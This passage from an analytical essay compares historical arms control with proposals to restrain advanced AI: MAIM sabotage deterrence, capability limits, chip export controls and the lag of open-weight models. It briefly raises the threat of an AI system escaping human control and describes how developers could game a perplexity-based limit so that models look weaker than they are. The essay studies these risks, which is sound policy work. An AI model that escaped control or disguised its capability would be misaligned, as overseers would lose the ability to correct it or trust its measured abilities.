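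The convention has done less against small quantities. A government can hide enough poison for one murder far more easily than enough for a war. The OPCW lists documented uses of chemical weapons in Iraq, Malaysia and Britain. Its laboratories have found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine. Police may use CS, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare, and members need not let inspectors check their stocks of it. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of epibatidine, a frog toxin that laboratories can also synthesise.

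### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it did not set up an inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme. From 1973 much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

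In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected a violation but could not prove it. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

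The delay in detection badly undermined a bargain that depends on punishing cheats. In the repeated game described earlier, if cheating stayed hidden for 16 years, the weight that players must give to the next year for the bargain to hold would rise from 0.5 to about 0.96.

During the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real violations and might expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe this combination of problems. It was less severe for chemical weapons, partly because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent but can grow a biological weapon from a small culture, so it doesn't need a large biological stockpile that inspectors could find.

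The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. In the Navalny case, the OPCW's director-general noted that a toxin like epibatidine can fall under both the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but only the chemical one has its own organisation and designated laboratories to deal with it. American compliance reports have accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive biological programmes, which both countries deny.

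### Ballistic missiles

Governments did not always treat missiles as a special danger. After the 1973 Middle East war, Henry Kissinger was willing to give Israel Pershing missiles in return for a peace agreement with Egypt, according to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. By the 1980s, missile sales by the Soviet Union and China had caused alarm, as had new missile programmes in countries such as Argentina, Brazil and India. The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* describes how seven industrial democracies negotiated common export rules in secret and announced them on 16 April 1987. The resulting Missile Technology Control Regime now has 35 members.

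The Missile Technology Control Regime is not a treaty and cannot punish anyone. Each member licenses its own exports, with a strong presumption against selling missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members do not export factories for such missiles at all. The negotiators chose 500 kilograms as the weight of a fairly simple nuclear weapon, and 300 kilometres as the distance that matters in the smallest regions where they thought nuclear war was likely.

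Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, credits diplomacy based on these rules with many successes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended their joint Condor II missile programme in 1990. Brazil stopped two programmes, South Africa gave up its missiles and space rockets, and Libya agreed in 2003 to eliminate its larger missiles. He concedes that outside events, such as new governments and the collapse of the Soviet Union, helped in nearly every case.

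In the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu gives domestic politics and reduced regional tensions at least as much credit in Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa. Iraq left the Condor project to build its own missiles, and Taiwan and South Korea turned to cruise missiles. Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to send M-9 and M-11 missiles to Pakistan as a success, but Sidhu lists their shipment among the failures. American intelligence concluded by 1999 that Pakistan had M-11s, so Spector is too generous on that point.

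Both agree that the controls failed to stop India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. All five had dangerous enemies and strong reasons to persist. They could also find help. China promised to halt missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, but Chinese companies kept selling. Companies in member states leaked technology too, and Iraq's 2002 declaration to the Security Council listed nine American and seven British suppliers. India used the embargoes as an argument for making its own components, so the embargoes may have strengthened support for the programme they were meant to slow.

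Russia and Ukraine are both members, and SIPRI (2022) reported that the invasion made the consensus needed for decisions even harder to reach. Russia has since fired ballistic missiles at Ukraine that it obtained from North Korea, whose missile programme is one of those its fellow members most want to restrict. Iranian missiles have also reached the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, so the controls have not kept such weapons from non-state groups.

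### Armed drones

The missile rules also cover large drones, but drones have spread much faster than missiles. About 60 countries had military drones in 2010 and 95 had them in 2019, according to a Bard College report that Pickrell (2019) describes. Most of these were unarmed. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, counted almost a dozen states with armed drones in 2016.

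*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) presented the first systematic data on who acquired drones. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek them, but technical capacity strongly predicted which countries got the most advanced models. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), which studied armed drones from 1994 to 2019, found that after 2010 non-democracies became more likely than democracies to get them.

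A change in supply helps explain that shift. The United States refused most requests for armed drones, while China, which had not joined the missile regime, was willing to sell them. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues that the regime's limits helped China enter the market. Turkey is a member, but its popular Bayraktar TB2 carries far less than 500 kilograms, so the strictest rules do not apply to it. Iran supplied Russia with attack drones from 2022, and Russia now builds its own version. Ukraine makes millions of small drones a year, largely from commercial parts.

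Buyers are harder to stop when there are more suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a buyer, the buyer fails to find a seller 81 per cent of the time with two suppliers, but only 35 per cent of the time with ten. The true effect is probably larger, because a supplier that expects others to sell has less reason to refuse.

In September 2025 the United States largely gave up trying to deny other countries large drones. It now reviews exports of these drones as it reviews those of fighter aircraft, which lets it sidestep the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*. An official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* said the aim was to lead the market "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". This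 fits Gheorghe's theory that competition between suppliers defeats restraint. The spread of drones also raises concerns about chemical weapons, and in March 2026 the OPCW was preparing a workshop on the danger that non-state groups might use drones to spread toxic chemicals.

### The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War the United States and its allies also tried to deny advanced technology to a rival great power. From 1949 they coordinated their export controls through a committee in Paris known as CoCom, which eventually had 17 members. Its control lists covered arms, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods such as computers and precision machine tools. It had no founding treaty, and exceptions needed every member's consent.

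The allies shared an enemy, but Western European countries had more trade to lose than the United States by restricting exports to it. Their governments won large cuts to the lists of restricted exports in 1954. In 1982 President Reagan imposed sanctions to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The companies' governments told them to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months.

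Companies also cheated. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false export papers to sell equipment for making quieter submarine propellers to a Soviet shipyard. CoCom heard of the sale in 1985 from a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal. Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter, so experts disagree about how much the sale helped.

Soviet computers stayed years behind American ones, though central planning would have held them back even without an embargo. Soviet intelligence devoted great effort to stealing Western technology, which is better evidence that the embargo had an effect, because theft would have made little sense if the goods had been easy to buy or build. The embargo probably delayed Soviet access to Western technology, but it could not keep any particular machine out permanently.

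CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, and its members cannot veto one another's sales. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have therefore coordinated their controls on Russia, and some controls on AI chips, outside the Arrangement. Ukrainian investigators still find Western electronics in the wreckage of Russian missiles and drones.

### Whether states give up only what they do not need

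The table compares the cases. The entries on detection and military value are rough judgements.

| Technology | Bottleneck | Suppliers | Detection | Military value | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material | Few | Good at declared plants, poor at hidden ones | Very high | Treaty with inspections; export controls | Nine holders |
| Chemical weapons | Ingredients, many with civilian uses | Many | Fair for stockpiles, poor for small amounts | Low against protected troops | 1993 ban with inspections | Declared stockpiles destroyed; some use continues |
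| Biological weapons | Skill in producing and spreading agents | Many | Very poor | Disputed | 1972 ban without inspections | Huge Soviet violation |
| Ballistic missiles | Engines, guidance and factories | Few at first, then more | Good once a state tests them | High | 1987 export controls | Some programmes ended; five determined states continued |
| Armed drones | Little for small models | Many | Poor, because civilian models look alike | High and rising | Missile export rules, loosened in 2025 | Rapid spread |
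| Advanced goods for the Soviet bloc | Machine tools and computers | Up to 17 allies | Poor, because buyers used false papers | High but indirect | Informal embargo, 1949–1994 | Delay, with leaks |

A simpler explanation than bottlenecks or detection is that states give up only weapons of little use to them. It fits the great powers' decisions on chemical weapons fairly well. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive gas, and a nuclear power does not need gas to deter anyone. In 1985, eight years before the convention, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, although the army still planned to build newer chemical weapons. Nixon likewise gave up biological weapons while keeping nuclear ones. The explanation also fits drones, which are useful and which hardly any government has agreed to do without.

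Low military value can explain why the leading powers signed the bans on chemical and biological weapons, but not whether everyone else would obey them. The explanation fails when governments disagree about which weapons are useful. Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons enough to build a vast programme after promising to have none, and Assad found chemical weapons useful against rebels and civilians who had no protection.

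Nuclear weapons are an even harder case, because more than 180 states have promised to forgo the most powerful weapon there is. Many of them never wanted it, but South Korea and Taiwan did, and they stopped pursuing it under pressure from a power that controlled supplies they needed. The anti-satellite talks are a different kind of counterexample. According to Vaynman and Volpe, both superpowers saw the danger of an arms race in space but could not find a safe way to verify a ban.

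Usefulness is also hard to judge in advance. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected in 2016 that drones would not be decisive in wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down. In Ukraine, both armies have since come to depend on drones cheap enough to lose in large numbers. To test the explanation fairly, researchers therefore have to rate each weapon's usefulness before looking at which ones states kept.

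Great powers therefore seem to renounce their own weapons most readily when they can do without them, but stopping a determined third state seems to require a bottleneck that a few suppliers control. Six cases are too few to measure how much each condition matters, especially since technologies with many suppliers also tend to be hard to monitor.

Chemical and biological weapons are the most useful pair for judging whether inspections work, because the great powers had limited use for either and banned both outright, but only the chemical ban provided for inspectors. Syria hid part of its chemical programme from the start and never convinced inspectors that its declaration was complete, but it gave up 1,300 tonnes of its stockpile. The Soviet Union hid an entire biological weapons industry while it was a party to the biological ban. The comparison suggests that inspections help, but it is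 not conclusive, because Syria was a much weaker state under threat of attack and the Cold War had ended by the time governments agreed to the chemical ban.

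## The argument for deterrence and nonproliferation in advanced AI

Advanced AI shares features with both nuclear weapons and drones. Training the strongest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, a bottleneck that outsiders can monitor. But the models also have many civilian uses, and anyone who obtains a finished model's files can copy them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restrain superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the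 other even after a surprise attack.

### From a decisive lead to a threat of sabotage

The argument has five steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even disarm its nuclear rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome threatens its rivals' survival.
2. A promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure them, because nothing could hold the winner to it afterwards.
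3. Rivals can see such a project coming and disrupt it, since it depends on large data centres, scarce chips and companies with weak security.
4. They will therefore threaten sabotage and carry it out if necessary, starting with covert disruption and keeping military strikes as a last resort.
5. A government that expects this will not bid for dominance.

The first step depends mainly on what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. The second step is a commitment problem like the one behind preventive war.

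Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should try to make the arrangement work. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation if, for example, they thought sabotage was likely but would probably lead to nuclear war. The recommendation includes talks about which projects are unacceptable, an agreed ladder of responses, verification, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

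### Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists

Threats against AI projects can deter only actors that have such projects. A terrorist group seeking help with a biological weapon has no data centre to lose and may need only a copy of a model that someone else trained. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore propose a separate nonproliferation policy for terrorists and rogue states, modelled on controls over weapons materials. Governments would license exports of advanced chips and track where the chips go. Developers would protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. They would also verify customers' identities before allowing sensitive uses and train models to refuse dangerous requests.

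Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material, because few companies can make the best ones. Model weights are harder to control. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material, but someone who steals weights has a finished model, which takes far fewer chips to run than to train. Chip controls are therefore better at limiting who can train a powerful model than who can use a stolen one.

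Rival powers should find it easier to cooperate on nonproliferation than on limiting each other, as they did with nuclear terrorism. But nonproliferation conflicts with MAIM over how secure AI companies should be. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rival states can see what they are doing and disrupt it. If a foreign intelligence service can steal a model's weights, a criminal group may be able to steal them too, or they may leak from the service. The two policies are compatible only if security is good enough to stop criminals and small states but not great powers, which is a narrow range.

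### Prevention instead of punishment

As in nuclear deterrence, each side in AI deterrence restrains itself because it expects the other to act. This similarity is important, but the two arrangements differ in most other respects.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | A nuclear attack | One state's development of superintelligence |
| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the capability exists |
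| What it must know first | That an attack has happened | Where a research project is heading |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | At least the project, and more if the conflict spreads |
| Effect of better protection | Well-protected missiles calm both sides, because neither can disarm the other | Well-protected data centres alarm rivals, because only heavier attacks could stop them |

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, accepts that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack. The comparison is less encouraging than it was in September 2025, because Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. A state whose data centres had been attacked would have the same reason to hide the next ones it built.

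*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why fear of disaster restrains a nuclear power but may not restrain a state racing to build advanced AI. Let *V* be the gain from a successful nuclear first strike, π the chance that it succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* a fixed cost. Striking pays only if *V* exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

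If *I* is 10, π is one half and *D* is 1,000, the gain must exceed 1,020 for a first strike to be worthwhile. Doubling *D* raises this threshold to 2,020, so worse retaliation makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI race, the corresponding threshold does not include *D*, because a country that waits would suffer just as much if its rival's system caused a catastrophe.

The threat of sabotage, which is meant to restrain governments, may carry too small a penalty. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argue that a government loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival wreck it. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100, a project costs 10, and rivals would stop four bids in five. The expected value of a bid is then 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the government goes ahead. To deter it, rivals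 would have to stop more than nine bids in ten or impose an additional loss of more than 12.5 on each failed bid.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it fails to deter. A government that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and it may choose slower methods than a full recursion. If it presses on, its rivals learn how determined it is. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay a project, but in making it they give up the fifth step of the argument, and a government that has already paid to protect its data centres has less to fear from the next threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that a slowdown on both sides has advantages, warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the arrangement would be dangerously unstable.

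### Whether a lead would be decisive

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, objects that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn months into a much larger gap. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on possibly doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a country that started six months ahead would have done what used to be five years' worth of research before its rival began.

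Five years of research would not by itself bring military dominance, because new weapons still have to be built and tested. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon before the other side noticed, because states can isolate their command systems from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive. Waltz argued that a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. AI may also make warheads harder to find. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI could help nuclear deterrence survive by improving military deception and acting as a "fog of war machine".

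MAIM, however, requires only that a rival expects to lose its independence, whether or not it is right. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China will expect this if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The main reason for doubt is that many influential people in China are sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they remain sceptical, China might ignore a project that would produce a decisive lead. A rival could also make the opposite mistake and attack a project that would never have produced one.

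### Seeing a rival's progress

Even a government convinced of the danger has to know when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the key assumption is that there is a level of progress outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold for AI Frontiers, gives four reasons to doubt that outsiders could do this.

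Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms can produce a large advance without more of any of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model developed much more cheaply than those of its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to follow, and it takes place in many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen in the United States. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research too, so the target may treat monitoring as part of the race. Arnold's last point is a version of the transparency–security trade-off.

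Even accurate intelligence could produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. It would flag four or five real bids and nine or ten harmless projects. A government that attacked every flagged project would hit a harmless one about two times in three.

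Outsiders may learn of a change in AI progress months after it begins. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published scores for how well its models predict text, a basic measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, found that the measure had been improving about seven times faster since February than in 2022–2025. The public therefore learned of the acceleration some nine months after it began, and only because OpenAI chose to publish the scores. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner, but the episode supports Arnold's view that satellite images of data centres are not enough.

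Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their verification proposals would improve visibility. They are right that critics should compare MAIM with an uncontrolled race rather than with a safe world. But as a prediction, MAIM depends on states being able to see each other's projects now. If they cannot, the danger of the race is a reason to improve monitoring, but it does not show that deterrence already works.

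Speed is the hardest part of the problem. Abecassis thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. In Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes, a watcher rarely catches a programme in its last stage if that stage is short, and the same should be true of AI. If progress is very slow, rivals can keep up and nobody gets a decisive lead. MAIM therefore works best when a recursion is fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to notice and respond. This is a narrower claim than the original argument makes, though Delaney thinks this middle case is likely.

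### Red lines and the ladder of escalation

A threat deters best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous recursion as the red line, but companies are approaching it gradually. OpenAI lists "Build an automated AI researcher" among its three core goals (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). Its competitor Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). AI already helps such companies build AI, so a rival would have to judge when that help had become full automation. A government could also advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war.

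Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the American power grid to test where that line is. But a blackout is obvious when it happens, so only the response is uncertain. With AI, the forbidden act is also hard to recognise, so a government might cross the line without knowing it, or its rival might wrongly think it had.

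Supporters of MAIM recommend a ladder of escalation because mild sabotage could serve as a warning before anything worse. Each step would show that the attacker was serious and leave time to negotiate. But AI data centres also support the economy and the armed forces, so the target may see a limited attack as the start of a larger one. Arnold describes how pressure to strike first could build even before any attack, because each government fears that its rival will strike once it believes a breakthrough is close. Escalating in steps also takes time, so the ladder would help least in a fast recursion.

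Delaney combines these considerations into a rough estimate, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects superintelligence in American hands to disempower it | 70% |
| If so, it takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
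| All three | About 25% |

The result depends heavily on judgements that nobody can measure. If each probability were 80 per cent, the result would be 51 per cent, and if each were 50 per cent, it would be about 13 per cent. The second claim, as Delaney defines it, also counts only delays caused by actual attacks. It excludes the case in which the threat is so believable that Washington never tries to race, even though MAIM would then have succeeded completely. The estimate may therefore understate the chance that deterrence works. It still helps show where people disagree. Someone who thinks China would fear escalation too much to attack would lower the second probability, while someone who expects American hawks to prevail would lower the third.

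The argument also leaves open whether a slower project would be safe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges mutual threats of sabotage likely to be safer than an international arms race, but warns that states could still build an AI system that escapes human control. Time gained through sabotage helps only if researchers use it to work out how to keep such a system under control.

### Limits instead of threats

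*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium on superintelligence. This is compatible with the finding that fear of disaster does not slow the race. Suppose that a country gains 100 if it wins the race and loses 50 if another country wins, and that a project costs 10. If anyone races, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every country loses 1,000 and nobody wins. If two countries race, they are equally likely to win.

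| | If the rival races | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | −87.5 | −20 |
| **Hold back** | −145 | 0 |

A country does better by racing if its rival races, and by holding back if its rival holds back. This is Jervis's Stag Hunt, in which cooperation fails only when the players mistrust each other. The size of the catastrophe is decisive when the rival holds back, but it makes no difference when the rival races, because the country then suffers the catastrophe whatever it does.

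Governments also have to agree that the danger is real. If a country puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent instead of 10, racing alone is worth 35 to it, and it will break a moratorium. A threat of sabotage could prevent this. If rivals would stop four projects in five before they became dangerous, racing alone would be worth −1, and the country would hold back. Threats and agreed limits can therefore support each other if each side can tell whether the other is complying.

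The leading American companies began publicly discussing such limits in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit not to cross certain capability levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) suggests defining these levels by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that on average gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. "Pretraining loss" is the logarithm of perplexity.

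On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

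Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's older models. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

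Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but would predict ordinary text worse and so look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules. Pachocki had already conceded that scores are hard to compare between companies and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. OpenAI measured its own models on text from its private codebase, so a common limit would need a shared test that no developer can train on.

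Both companies say they want limits, yet they disagree about how to measure progress. Verification between rival states would be harder. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, and a government would worry more about revealing this to a military rival. A state could also cheat by keeping its best model secret and submitting a weaker one for testing, so inspectors would need to know what its data centres were training as well as how its declared models scored.

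The American companies could ask their own government to enforce a limit, but the United States and China operate under anarchy, with no authority above them to enforce one. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a data centre that violated it, even in a country that had not joined. Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to come first and lead to agreements, since wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. Under either approach, a limit on a great power would rest on the same threat of force as MAIM, but states would have agreed on when to use it.

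## How AI capabilities have spread so far

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on whether a great power can hold back AI. How to interpret that evidence depends on what the government is trying to achieve. It can slow a rival just by staying ahead, but to keep a capability from terrorists it has to deny that capability to everyone for as long as it is dangerous. A four-month lead may therefore matter a great deal between armies but do little to stop a terrorist group that can wait four months.

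### The chip controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and has both tightened and loosened them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-term expansion "in fits and starts".

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
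| November 2023 | Licences required for sales to Chinese-headquartered firms and their subsidiaries in other countries |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets worldwide licensing tiers for chips and controls some model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming denial |
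| November 2026 | New limits on renting chips to Chinese firms from data centres abroad; most of the Diffusion Rule formally rescinded |

The H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The January rule, printed in the Federal Register (2026), requires the exporter to certify for each sale that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment. Chips made in Asia therefore have to enter the United States first, where they would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy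 for Exports* (2026) explains.

These conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". A policy of staying ahead still allows China to have many powerful chips, so it cannot also prevent China from gaining the capabilities those chips provide.

A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on the same chip in Malaysia. BIS (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop such arrangements from defeating the limits on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", the rules' measure of speed. That is equal to about 570 chips rated at 21,000, the limit below which the January rule applies. The largest AI data centres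 have hundreds of thousands of chips. Sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres linked into one network. A Chinese company might therefore stay below it by renting chips from several unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work for running many copies of a finished model.

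### How chips got through

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is at the centre of the largest known smuggling investigation. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports suspicions that it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal case. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent on to another country, and Malaysia is also investigating. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (CyberScoop, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion, but only some of the chips from those deals may have reached China.

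Chinese companies may have obtained more chips by buying them openly through subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that such sales need a licence, and said that this had been the rule since November 2023, as Quartz (2026) reports. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reports a claim that BIS had not been enforcing the rule and that subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Trump administration officials dispute whether the loophole ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Shipments of AI chips to Malaysia rose by 366 per cent while the authorities were cracking down on smuggling, as one would expect if buyers had switched routes. But the rise may also reflect the data centres that Malaysia was building for customers from other countries.

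Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that reached Chinese companies by each route. This makes the controls hard to judge, because a small lag by Chinese companies could mean either that the controls do not matter much or that they would have mattered if the United States had enforced them.

Enforcement also competed with other aims, as it had when Washington needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The remote-access rule eventually took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

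### Whether the controls slowed China

Defending the policy in November, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". But if Chinese chips are that far behind, companies should be eager to buy better ones. They may have ordered few because domestic chips are better than Bessent thinks, because Beijing will accept worse chips for the sake of independence, or because they could already rent or smuggle something better than an H200. The American embargo may also be helping China's chip industry by guaranteeing it customers, much as missile embargoes gave India an argument for making its own components.

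The models are easier to compare than the chips. Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key releases since 2023. Meta and the French company Mistral made all four of the 2023 models, but Chinese companies made nine of the ten released from January 2025 to August 2026. The lag of open-weight models is therefore also a fair guide to how far behind Chinese developers are, though some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

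Studies measure the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in different ways. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days an open-weight model takes to match a proprietary model's score. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which open-weight models have trailed by an average of 8 points since January 2026, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions from those with secret ones.

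| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo (American), 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
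| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

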